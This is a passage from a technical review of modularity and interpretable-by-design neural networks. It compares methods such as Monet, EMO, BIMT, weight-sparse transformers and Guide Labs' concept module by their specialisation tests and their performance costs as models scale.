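EMO's experts are large, and each has to cover many topics. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tried to make experts small enough that each would handle a single concept. Their models have 262,144 experts in every layer.

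Storing so many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet builds its experts from interchangeable halves. One version has 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and every pairing counts as an expert, for a total of 262,144. Each expert shares the weights of its input half with 511 others and those of its output half with another 511. The router scores the input halves and output halves separately, then uses every pairing of the halves it selects, so it doesn't choose experts independently of one another.

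Park and colleagues compared Monet with dense models of almost the same size, all trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy over eight tests for the better of their two designs.

| Monet | Dense model | Monet, no examples | Dense, no examples | Monet, five examples | Dense, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 million | 770 million | 45.3% | 46.3% | 48.5% | 49.2% |
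| 1.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 47.8% | 48.4% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 4.1 billion | 3.8 billion | 51.1% | 52.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Monet was behind by 0.6 to 1.7 points each time, despite having slightly more parameters.

Experts often respond to a recognisable kind of text. One expert responds to the names of US states. Another responds to "Bay" only in words such as "Bayesian", which suggests it detects a statistical concept, although it could be detecting a piece of a word. Park and colleagues contrast it with an expert labelled "Bay Areas", but seven of the ten examples they list for that expert are the word "Water" in the names of water agencies. They acknowledge they haven't measured how accurate such explanations are.

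Their deletion experiments are stronger evidence, and EMO lacks a test of this kind. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as for any other subject. Removing a subject's experts lowered the MMLU score on that subject by 2.7 points on average, and by up to 5.5 for chemistry, while most other scores barely changed. The model scored only about 35 per cent on MMLU to begin with, so it had little knowledge to lose.

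The effect was much larger in a version trained on computer code. Deleting the Python experts lowered the model's success rate in Python by 30.6 points, but in the other five languages by only 1.1 points on average. Across all six languages, deleting a language's experts lowered the success rate in that language by 9.1 to 30.6 points. Each group of experts is therefore necessary mainly for its own language.

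This still doesn't explain how the experts write Python. In the forum post *Interpretable by Construction*, a developer of small models based on Monet warns that knowing what activates an expert doesn't reveal what it computes. A reader of the post added that two experts could encode three meanings: one for each expert when it is active alone, and a third when both are active. A correct description of each expert would then still miss some of what the model represents.

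### Specialisation inside experts

The expert may also be the wrong unit to study. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines individual neurons in six mixture-of-experts models. The researchers scored each neuron by combining the strength of its activation, the router's weight for its expert and the size of the neuron's outgoing weights. For each of nine kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese, they selected the highest-scoring 6.25 per cent of neurons in every layer.

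Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random selection would give about 6 per cent. The neurons important to only one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons important to other kinds. Someone who labels a whole expert "medicine" may therefore overlook much of what it does.

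Stable routing can also hide changes inside the experts. Between successive saved versions of OLMoE during its main training, the ranking of experts by importance had a median correlation of 0.99, while the ranking of neurons had a correlation of 0.94. The changes in neuron ranking accumulated, and the correlation between the first and last saved versions was only 0.34.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports tests with probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. In mixtures of experts, a probe that used a single neuron often did almost as well as one that used several, while in dense models it did much worse. Sparse routing may therefore reduce superposition, which would make each expert easier to analyse.

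Zhou and colleagues didn't include EMO among their six models. EMO makes the tokens of a document share a pool of experts, but it doesn't restrict how the neurons within an expert are divided among the subjects that expert handles.

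## Whether separated weights perform separate functions

Penalties on connections can help interpretability only if separate weights lead to separate functions. The argument that they will is that two modules that can exchange very little information can't pass unfinished work to each other, so each should complete some part of the task alone and pass on only the result. In Béna and Goodman's two-digit task, the result is a single bit (odd or even), which can't convey the image of a digit, so the module that receives the image has to recognise the digit.

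Separated weights don't perform separate functions if the task doesn't divide into separate parts. In the grid world with two keys, the modules for horizontal and vertical movement both used the information about which key to fetch, even under a strong penalty. Networks also formed clusters while memorising random labels, a task with no parts.

Modules can also duplicate each other's work. Having few connections between modules limits what each can receive from the others, but not what it can compute from its own input. If every module receives the whole input and is large enough, each can perform the whole task. The three branches that BIMT produced for modular addition seem to partly duplicate each other, since each probably performs an imperfect version of the same calculation.

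Superposition is another obstacle, because a penalty on connections between modules doesn't affect how features share neurons within a module. A module of 50 neurons could represent 200 features from several unrelated tasks and still have no connection to other modules.

### A separated layer in a mixed network

Information can also take a route that the penalty doesn't cover. Suppose a network has to tell pictures of cats from pictures of trucks. Let *c* be 1 if there is a cat and 0 if not, and let *t* be the same for a truck. An early layer, which has no penalty, computes two mixtures, 2*c* + *t* and *c* + 2*t*. The next layer has a penalty and two modules. Module A receives only the first mixture and passes it on unchanged, and module B does the same with the second. No weight connects the modules, so the share of squared weight inside them is a perfect 1. The last layer, again without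 a penalty, combines their outputs:

cat score = (2A − B)/3, truck score = (2B − A)/3.

| Picture | Module A | Module B | Both on | A off | B off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 | cat 1, truck 0 | cat −0.33, truck 0.67 | cat 1.33, truck −0.67 |
| Truck | 1 | 2 | cat 0, truck 1 | cat −0.67, truck 1.33 | cat 0.67, truck −0.33 |

The network is always right, but its modules don't perform separate functions. Each module responds to both cats and trucks, and each score depends on both modules.

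Ablation could hide this from a researcher who looked only at accuracy. With A off, the network labels every picture a truck, so accuracy falls from 100 per cent to zero on cats and stays at 100 per cent on trucks. With B off, the reverse happens. Switching off either module changes both output scores, but the researcher would conclude that A is the cat module and B the truck module.

In a real network, the mixing could happen in any part that the penalty doesn't cover, such as the attention heads and residual stream of GPT-2. Penalizing one layer may even move the mixing to an adjacent layer that isn't penalized.

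### How much separation specialisation takes

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), each module of a small network had its own output layer, and the network's answer came only from the module with the largest output value. This prevented the modules from combining their results at the end, the most obvious way to bypass the limit on connections between them. They could communicate only through those connections, whose number the researchers controlled.

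This work extends their 2021 experiment, with modules of 25 neurons instead of 100 in the main test. For each module and digit, they calculated a score M between 0 (chance) and 1 (a perfect link). They obtained M in three ways, two of them much as in 2021. The third replaced the weight search with ablation: they switched off one module and measured how much worse a shared classifier became at recognising the digit. With modules A and B and digits 1 and 2,

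specialisation = ½ × |[M(A,1) − M(A,2)] − [M(B,1) − M(B,2)]|.

Suppose a classifier can read digit 1 from module A with 90 per cent accuracy and digit 2 with 40 per cent. Guessing gives 10 per cent, so the rescaled scores are 0.89 and 0.33. If module B has the same scores with the digits swapped, the network's specialisation is 0.56. If the classifier can read both digits perfectly from either module, the specialisation is 0.

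As in 2021, specialisation stayed weak until Q was close to its maximum of 0.5. Even at a Q of 0.4, 11 per cent of the possible connections between modules remain. With 25 neurons in each module, that is about 69 connections in each direction to carry a message that could be one bit long. With 100 neurons in each, it would be about 1,100. When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections, which Q doesn't measure. A large network could therefore have the same Q as a small one while its modules exchange far more information.

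Module size mattered more when both modules received both digits. In that case, the modules specialised only when they were too small for one module to recognise both digits, as the duplication problem would suggest. Specialisation also fell when the two digits were more often equal, because recognising one then reveals a lot about the other. Specialisation was stronger when the two inputs were letters from separate sets.

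When the bypass was closed and the modules competed to give the answer, one module often unexpectedly dominated the output and learned to recognise both digits. Modules in networks with a shared output layer were more specialised, even though that layer could mix their results. Closing the bypass is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for specialisation.

The scores also changed while a network processed a single input. These networks run for several steps, and in those with many connections, the modules became less specialised as soon as they started to communicate. A module could be specialised at one step and not at the next, so its score may depend on when the researcher measures it.

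*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) reports a related result for recurrent networks that had to remember two independent signals. Their neurons mixed the two functions unless training also reduced the mutual information between two groups of neurons (how much one group's activity reveals about the other's). With that constraint, the functions separated before the structure did, whereas weight penalties rely on the structure separating first.

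### Three tests of a useful module

Papers often use "specialised" for three different properties. A module passes the *removal* test if switching it off destroys one ability and leaves the others intact. It passes the *run-alone* test if it can still perform its task when the other modules are off. It passes the *explanation* test if a person can describe what it computes well enough to predict its output on new inputs.

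A module can pass one of these tests and fail another. If two modules duplicate each other, either can work alone, but removing one changes nothing. Removing a module that performs one essential step of a function can disable that function without affecting others, but the module may be useless alone. A module can also pass both the isolation and removal tests without anyone understanding how it works.

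Which test matters depends on what the modules are for. Deleting a model's knowledge of hazardous biology requires a module that can be removed cleanly, while saving memory requires modules that can run alone. The original hope, that researchers could understand a network one module at a time, depends on whether they can explain what each module does.

### Removing languages and removing subjects

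Some abilities can be removed from language models that were not trained to be modular. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They looked for neurons devoted to one of four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code) or one of four groups of exam subjects (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science).

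For each neuron in the MLPs, they measured the average size of its activation on each kind of input and divided it by the total over all four. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25 per cent for each. They then did the following for every language or subject:

1. They set aside the 0.1 per cent of neurons that were most active overall, because removing those damages everything.
2. They selected the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest share for that language or subject.
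3. They set those neurons' activations to zero and measured performance on all four.
4. They subtracted the damage from masking the same number of random neurons.

Across the models, 0.65 to 1.14 per cent of neurons had a share above 60 per cent for one language or for code. Masking a language's neurons raised the model's loss on that language by 1.8 to 3.4 on average and barely changed its loss on the others. A rise of 3.4 means the correct token's probability fell about thirtyfold.

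None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60 per cent for any one subject, although a simple classifier could identify the subject from the activations with more than 85 per cent accuracy. A subject can therefore be easy to detect without having neurons of its own to remove. Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage from masking as flat across subjects. This is a slight exaggeration, because masking the neurons selected for a subject did up to 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others.

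The paper attributes the difference to how many tokens the training texts share. Chinese and English have few tokens in common, so training on Chinese mostly changes weights that English doesn't use. Questions about biology and physics share most of their words, so training on either updates the same weights. The paper concludes that separable groups form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level".

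This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the cause without training any models to test it. They could, for example, have trained one model on ordinary text and another on text in which biology had its own vocabulary. They also used different measures for the two comparisons: loss on running text for languages and accuracy on multiple-choice questions for subjects. The neurons for Spanish and Chinese were mostly in the final layers, so masking them may prevent a model from writing the language without removing its ability to understand it.

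The "only where" claim is also hard to reconcile with EMO. Its training text had the same overlap of words between subjects, but its expert subsets could handle a subject alone, unlike those of an ordinary mixture trained on the same data. A routing rule can therefore produce a division that the tokens alone don't, although this result comes from running expert subsets alone rather than removing them.

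Masking the code neurons did not cleanly remove programming ability either, because the models also lost much of their ability in mathematics. Their accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than when random neurons were masked. The test had only 150 problems, and masking random neurons in Qwen raised its score by 5 points, so small differences are unreliable, but the drop was large in all three models.

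### Learning to run alone

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) compared a weight penalty with competition between modules. They divided a layer of 512 neurons in an image classifier into four modules. For each image, only the module with the strongest activations stayed on. As in ModuleFormer, an extra loss term encouraged a decisive choice of module for each image and even use of the modules overall. Using 100 ImageNet categories, they trained this network, an ordinary one, and one with the clusterability penalty of Golechha and colleagues.

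The table's third column gives the mutual information between an image's category and the module that responds most strongly to the image. It is 0 if the module reveals nothing about the category, and at most 1.39 with four modules. For the last two columns, the researchers assigned each category to the module that responded most strongly to the largest number of its images, then ablated one module at a time. These columns show how many more points of accuracy the network lost on the ablated module's categories than on the rest.

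| Network | Accuracy | Information about category | Ablation gap, middle layer | Ablation gap, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.049 | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.649 | 11.0 | 18.2 |

The weight penalty achieved almost nothing on the information measure, while competition achieved a lot. The ablation results were less one-sided. In the middle layer, the competing modules were barely more specific than blocks of neurons in the ordinary network, and the modules from the weight penalty were twice as specific. Rossigneux and Haroun point out that the penalised network assigned its categories very unevenly, as if it had two and a half modules instead of four. That makes its higher specificity less useful, but it doesn't explain why the competing modules did so little better than the ordinary network.

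The competing modules had learned to work alone and interfered with one another when they ran together. In one run with competing modules in the middle layer, the network was 58.1 per cent accurate with one module on and 53.5 per cent accurate with all four on. When two layers had competing modules, accuracy was 59.4 per cent with one module on in each layer and 36.2 per cent with all of them on.

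A control experiment traced this ability to switching modules off during training. When the same extra loss was used but every module stayed on, the modules still specialised in different categories, but they didn't work reliably alone because they had come to depend on each other. The modular GPT-2 was also trained with all its modules on, and for about 80 per cent of its predictions no single module was enough. A weight penalty discourages modules from exchanging information, but it doesn't train them to work alone.

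### Saying what a module computes

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested the more basic question of whether a cluster's neurons have anything in common. They studied image classifiers trained without a modularity penalty and grouped the neurons by spectral clustering, using either the weights or the correlations between activations. They then compared each cluster's neurons in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

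They first measured how much accuracy fell when they removed a cluster. They then ranked each cluster against its random groups, expressed the ranks as fractions, and averaged their negative logarithms. A cluster that ranks first out of 20, meaning its removal reduces accuracy the most, scores about 3.7, and one that ranks last scores almost zero. The average expected by chance is 0.98. Weight-based clusters averaged 2.54 in VGG-16, a large network trained on ImageNet, and 1.50 in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10. In the smaller network, a few very important clusters raised the average, while the typical cluster mattered less than a random group.

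Hod and colleagues also generated an image to activate each cluster as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate the whole cluster, its neurons probably detect related features. Clusters based on correlations did well, as expected, since their neurons already tended to be active together. Clusters based only on weights are a fairer test. In VGG-16, the images for these clusters produced roughly 10 to 15 per cent more activation than the images for random groups.

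The clusters didn't specialise in classes. Removing one usually affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. The CIFAR-10 experiments with fixed clusters tested for modules specific to one class, such as ships or trucks. But a module might do one job that many classes share, such as detecting edges or fur, and a test by class would miss it. Hod and colleagues' method can't identify that job either. They describe the method as a way to find clusters worth investigating.

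Naming a module is easier than explaining what it does. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models by the text samples on which they were active. A language model summarised each group's samples to produce names such as "Algorithmic Programming". With 15 groups, a simple classifier predicted a sample's category from the groups' average activations with about 82 per cent accuracy.

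The groups are separate partly by definition, because the method assigns every neuron to exactly one group. The main experiments don't include switching a group off or running it alone. Each group's name describes when it is active. Armstrong and colleagues found that subjects can be easy to detect in one of the same Qwen models even when they can't be removed from it.

### Which modules passed which test

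The table applies the three tests to the main cases, including the ordinary language models for comparison.

| Modules | Clean removal | Runs alone | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT, formula with independent parts | yes | yes | yes, as a formula |
| BIMT, modular addition | no | no | partial |
| Grid-world agents | partly; both modules used the key | not tested | direction of movement |
| 2021 clusterability regulariser | not tested | not tested | none |
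| TopoLM and TopoNets | not tested | not tested | what some patches respond to |
| Fixed clusters in GPT-2 and Gemma | no clear gain over ordinary models | rarely, in GPT-2 | none |
| EMO's groups of experts | not tested | yes, with a small loss | subject only |
| Monet's experts | mostly, for programming languages | not tested | what activates them |
| Rossigneux and Haroun's competing modules | clearer than ordinary in one layer of two | yes | categories only |
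| Language neurons in Armstrong and colleagues' models | yes, except code | not tested | language only |

The modules in the larger models don't run entirely alone. EMO's groups still use the attention heads and the shared expert, and the competing modules still use all the other layers of the classifier.

Only the formula network passes all three tests, and Liu and colleagues chose a task that its two halves could do without exchanging information.

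## How the performance cost changes with model size

The formula network that passed all three tests was one of the smallest, but the penalty still raised its loss by 40 per cent. It's mostly unknown whether the increase would be larger or smaller in a large language model. No published study appears to have applied one modularity penalty to models of many sizes and measured the loss of each. The evidence comes from different methods tested at different sizes, and from two studies of other kinds of interpretable training.

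### Four kinds of cost

The performance cost is the only one that shows up in a table of test scores.

Modularity penalties also add to training time and memory use. The swaps in BIMT, for example, raised memory use by almost half, while a penalty on fixed clusters adds very little. Slower training steps multiply the extra training needed to make up for lost performance. If a penalised model needs twice as many training steps to match an ordinary model's loss, and each step takes 1.5 times as long, matching it takes three times as long.

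Hardware inefficiency means that a chip performs the same arithmetic more slowly. Graphics processors do most of their work in units called tensor cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* lists the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common chip, as about 989 trillion operations per second with tensor cores and 60 trillion without them. A network with randomly scattered zeros can't use the tensor cores efficiently. Modules could avoid this problem if the weights between large fixed clusters were exactly zero, because the remaining weights would form solid blocks and the chip could skip everything else. But most modularity penalties only shrink the weights between clusters, so the chip still has to multiply them.

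The last drawback is that a penalty applied from the start of training requires a new model, so it can't help someone who wants to understand an existing one. Some methods need less new training. Golechha and colleagues added their penalty by fine-tuning existing language models, and EMO's routing constraint worked fairly well when added for the last 5 per cent of training.

### The cases compared

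The table lists the largest model tested with each method. "Points" are percentage points or points on a test scored out of 100.

| Method | Largest model | Baseline | Performance cost | Interpretability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | MNIST classifier | no penalty | 0.3 points; up to 11 times the loss on formulas | diagrams, some ablation |
| BIMT, recurrent | 400 hidden neurons | L1 | little or none at equal sparsity | compactness of functional clusters |
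| BIMT variant, grid-world agents | two layers of 32 neurons | weaker penalties | moderate fall in success rate | editing modules |
| 2021 clusterability regulariser | fully connected networks | no penalty | little accuracy | none |
| Fixed clusters | Gemma | ordinary Gemma | lower score on chemistry questions | ablation |
| TopoLM | 130 million parameters | no spatial loss | loss of 3.075 instead of 2.966 | maps of word categories |
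| TopoNets | 125 million parameters (language) | no spatial loss | small drops on a grammar test | maps |
| Topoformer | 16-layer BERT | BERT with one head per layer | 1.6 points | maps, simple classifiers |
| Competing modules | ImageNet classifier, 100 categories | ordinary classifier | 1.0 point | ablation, running alone |
| Monet | 4.1 billion parameters | dense, 3.8 billion | 0.9 to 1.7 points | deleting experts |
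| EMO | 14 billion parameters | ordinary mixture of experts | 0.8 to 1.9 points on four of five measures | running groups of experts alone |

This table doesn't show how model size alone affects the cost, because the methods change along with the sizes. The methods tested on models with billions of parameters mostly restrict which experts work together, and leave the weights inside each expert alone. EMO, the largest model, lost less than 2 points, but we can't infer from that what a penalty on the weights themselves would do to a model with 14 billion parameters.

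Of the results in the table, Monet's come closest to showing how the performance loss changes with model size, because Park and colleagues trained it at three sizes. Without example questions in the prompt, its deficit against the dense models showed no steady trend. With five examples, the deficit grew with model size, but most of that growth depends on the largest model alone. Monet also has no penalty strength to hold constant across sizes.

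The lack of evidence at large sizes extends beyond modularity. Gao and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have tested most intrinsically interpretable architectures only at small or moderate scale.

### Converting a loss gap into compute

A gap of 0.109 in TopoLM's loss sounds small, but it's hard to judge without knowing how much work it takes to lower the loss by that amount. A scaling law provides a conversion. It is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to the computation used in training. The simplest form is

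L = a × C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and α are fitted constants. If the penalised model has loss L₁ and the ordinary one has loss L₂, the formula implies that an ordinary model could reach L₁ with less compute, by a factor of

(L₁ / L₂)^(1/α).

Suppose loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −α, with α = 0.05. TopoLM's loss divided by the ordinary model's is 3.075 / 2.966 = 1.037, and raising this to the power 1/0.05 = 20 gives 2.06. Under this assumption, adding the spatial loss hurt performance about as much as halving the training compute would have.

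In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) fitted a more recent law to ordinary next-token language models and got an exponent of 0.060. With that exponent, the factor is 1.037^(1/0.060), or about 1.8.

Both figures are rough. The laws come from models with different training text and tokens, and they assume that each model divides its compute optimally between size and data, which the TopoLM experiment didn't try to do. The figures also assume that the spatial loss caused the whole gap, although Rathi and colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

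The formula has a more serious flaw when it comes to large models. It allows the loss to fall towards zero, but no model can predict text perfectly, because writers really do have a choice of words. A more realistic law adds a floor:

L = L∞ + b × C^(−γ).

Madsen and colleagues estimate L∞ at 1.857 for their ordinary models. If we use that value for illustration and set γ to 0.16, the TopoLM gap again corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. If a much larger model had a loss of 2.2 and the spatial loss raised it by the same 0.109, the loss above L∞ would rise from 0.343 to 0.452, which corresponds to a factor of 5.6 in compute.

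So as models improve, a constant gap in loss corresponds to a much larger factor in compute. For that factor to stay at 1.8, the gap would have to shrink to about 0.03. Two researchers could look at the same results and disagree about whether the modular models were falling further behind, because one measured loss and the other measured compute.

### Why easy tasks predict so little

Most of the small networks had far more capacity than their tasks required. If a layer has 100 neurons and its task needs 50 features, a penalty that makes a third of the neurons useless still leaves 67, so accuracy doesn't change. But if the task would benefit from 10,000 features, the same penalty forces the network to drop some of them or represent more features per neuron.

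A modularity penalty takes away capacity that would have been useful to a language model, since scaling laws show that language models' loss keeps falling as they get larger. A digit classifier that is already right 98.5 per cent of the time would gain little from extra capacity.

A drop in accuracy also looks smaller when accuracy is already close to 100 per cent. BIMT lowered MNIST accuracy from 98.5 to 98.2 per cent, which raised the error rate by a fifth, from 1.5 to 1.8 per cent, although this difference is within the variation between runs. On a task with a 40 per cent error rate, the same proportional increase would lower accuracy by 8 percentage points.

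The small gap could also overstate the cost in larger models, which have more places to put each connection and may have room for modular arrangements that small models don't. Golechha expected the trade-off to get harder with larger models and harder tasks. But extra size adds capacity while a harder task uses it up, so the result depends on whether capacity or task difficulty grows faster.

Researchers have measured a trade-off between interpretability and capability across sizes in two places. Neither used a modularity penalty.

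### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI published the weight-sparse transformers mentioned in the background section. Instead of adding a term to the loss, they repeated the following at every training step:

1. They updated all the weights with an ordinary training algorithm.
2. In each matrix, they ranked the weights by absolute value.
3. They kept a fixed share of the largest and set the rest to zero.

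If half the weights are kept, a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 becomes 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, but only if its next update makes it larger in absolute value than one of the weights that were kept. The researchers started with every weight in use and gradually lowered the share they kept, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The method has no λ because the number of nonzero weights directly sets the strength of the constraint.

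They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to close one bracket or two, depending on whether a list is inside another list. Others require remembering what type of value a variable holds, or telling a `for` loop from a `while` loop.

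For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They trained an on/off switch for every neuron and every channel that reads from or writes to the residual stream, and fixed the switched-off parts at their average activation. The interpretability score was the number of connections left, averaged over the tasks. By this count, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in comparable dense models.

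Part of this reduction comes from how connections are counted. Every nonzero weight counts as a connection, so a dense model's circuit includes nearly every possible connection between its parts, while a sparse model's circuit includes only the few whose weights aren't zero. But those few connections were enough to do the task, and the researchers could explain some of them completely.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

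The researchers put the bracket circuit to a harder test. This circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did, so their description of the circuit passes the explanation test. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. Describing each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple.

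They also acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful by a stricter standard, which replaces the unused parts with values from random other texts instead of fixing them at their average. In early experiments, the circuits did much worse on this test.

#### The trade-off and its limits

The researchers then varied the number of nonzero weights and the width of the model. At a fixed width, having fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. When they widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits got smaller and the loss fell. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron.

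Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so more training doesn't automatically make a model easier to interpret.

Barez and colleagues suggest that increasing size and sparsity together may produce models that are both interpretable and capable. But the OpenAI researchers estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones, because even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place.

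They also report that keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 50 million nonzero weights has matrices with 50 billion positions, and the current training method calculates an update for every position. The improvement with width held over the range they tested, but using it at the scale of a leading language model would therefore take an extremely large amount of computation.

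The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps between their activations, to avoid relying on the sparse model alone. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" channel and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This result is preliminary and comes from small models, and the method still requires training the sparse model.

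#### Explaining one weight at a time

In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* followed up by testing whether single weights in such models have a role that can be described across all kinds of text, rather than in one task. The researchers removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model used those places to write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

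They tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.00006, the rule accounts for 85 per cent of the weight's effect. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75 per cent of the effect, and restoring the weight only where the rule didn't apply could recover at most 25 per cent. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would explain nothing.

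| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

These figures count only rules that still held on ten further samples of text. They are lower than the 12 to 31 per cent in the paper's abstract, a range that doesn't match the paper's main table. The two story models share an architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparsity made the weights easier to describe.

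Even so, the researchers found no reliable rule for most nonzero weights in the sparse models. Some of these weights may have roles that a short rule about neighbouring words can't express. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation. The researchers compared sparse with dense models but didn't vary the size, so they couldn't measure whether the share of weights that such rules can describe falls as models grow.

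### Guide Labs' concept module

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds language models meant to be interpretable, so they have an interest in finding that interpretability reduces performance only slightly. Their study covers a much wider range of compute than the modularity experiments, but it concerns a different kind of interpretability.

They inserted a concept module between the last layer of a transformer and the step that turns its activations into a score for each token. The module rewrites the activations as a sum of three parts:

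activations = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder.

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which the company used to label the training text. The model finds the discovered concepts itself, and the remainder holds whatever the other two parts miss. Extra loss terms train the module to detect the labelled concepts, leave little in the remainder, and keep the first two parts from containing the same information.

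Because the final step only multiplies and adds, every token's score is exactly the sum of three contributions, from known concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder. If the score for "Paris" is 6, known concepts might contribute 4, discovered concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.5. The two kinds of concepts would then account for 92 per cent of the score.

The split is exact, but it covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer still determines which concepts are active, and the module doesn't show how. Someone could learn that the concept "French cities" raised the score for "Paris" without learning why that concept was active.

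#### The fitted laws

Madsen and colleagues trained language models that predict the next token and diffusion models that fill in masked tokens, both with and without the module. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of four to six sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget. They then fitted a scaling law to the four estimates.

| Kind of model | Exponent α, ordinary | Exponent α, with module | Floor L∞, ordinary | Floor L∞, with module |
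|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 0.070 | 1.857 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 | 2.658 | 1.942 |

In the table, the loss of language models with the concept module falls faster with compute, and towards a lower floor, than the loss of models without it. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the module makes models better. The library is the same size for every model, so the module makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters, but only 4 per cent of one with 8 billion. The smallest models waste most of their capacity on it and start out with a poor loss, which makes the later improvement look steep.

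They conclude that the module imposes a small, fixed shift in the exponents and "not a scaling tax". This is an odd way to express a cost, because the gap between two power laws with different exponents changes as compute grows. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the exponents in the table would lower the next-token model's loss by 7 per cent relative to the ordinary model's, and the diffusion model's by 12 per cent. The table doesn't give the gap in loss at equal compute, which would be more useful.

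The floors are also doubtful. They should depend mainly on how predictable the text is, which adding a module doesn't change. The estimate of 1.193 has a 90 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 1.6, so the data don't determine the floor precisely.

#### Extrapolating to 8 billion parameters

The company also trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model with the concept module, on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its loss was 2.72. The law with a floor, fitted to the small models, had predicted 2.61, which is much closer than the 2.25 predicted without a floor. But with the fitted exponent of 0.072, the remaining error corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. With errors this large, the forecast could easily miss a performance cost as large as TopoLM's.

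Madsen and colleagues also didn't compare Steerling-8B with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. They compared it with public models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute, and it came within about 10 per cent of those models' average test scores. This is a respectable result for the compute used, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the module from differences in data and training.

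Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that interpretability improved with size. With larger training budgets, the module detected concepts more accurately, kept known and discovered concepts more separate, accounted for more of each prediction, and had concepts whose associated words better matched their labels. The researchers fitted another set of scaling laws to distinguish the effect of parameters from that of data. Detection and separation depended mostly on the number of parameters, while the match with human labels depended mostly on the amount of text.

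These metrics measure whether the concept module works as intended. They can't show that a large model with the module is easier to understand than a small model without one, because training directly rewards the first three and an ordinary model has no concept module to score.

The forecasts for Steerling-8B were also more mixed than the post suggests. Guide Labs reports that concepts separated better than predicted, scoring 1.55 against a forecast of 2.16 (lower is better). That forecast came from the law based on compute alone. The more detailed law, which fitted the small models better, predicted 0.62, so the result was much worse than that law predicted. Madsen and colleagues also found that the two kinds of concept became more entangled in the last third of the main training run, and that a late version of the model didn't respond reliably to steering through its concepts.

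### What a study of modularity would need

A comparable study of a modularity penalty would train one architecture at several sizes, on the same text, with several values of λ at each size. These values must include zero, so that each penalised model can be compared with one trained without the penalty. Five sizes, five values of λ and three random initialisations would require 75 training runs. Most of them would use only a small fraction of the compute needed to train the largest model.

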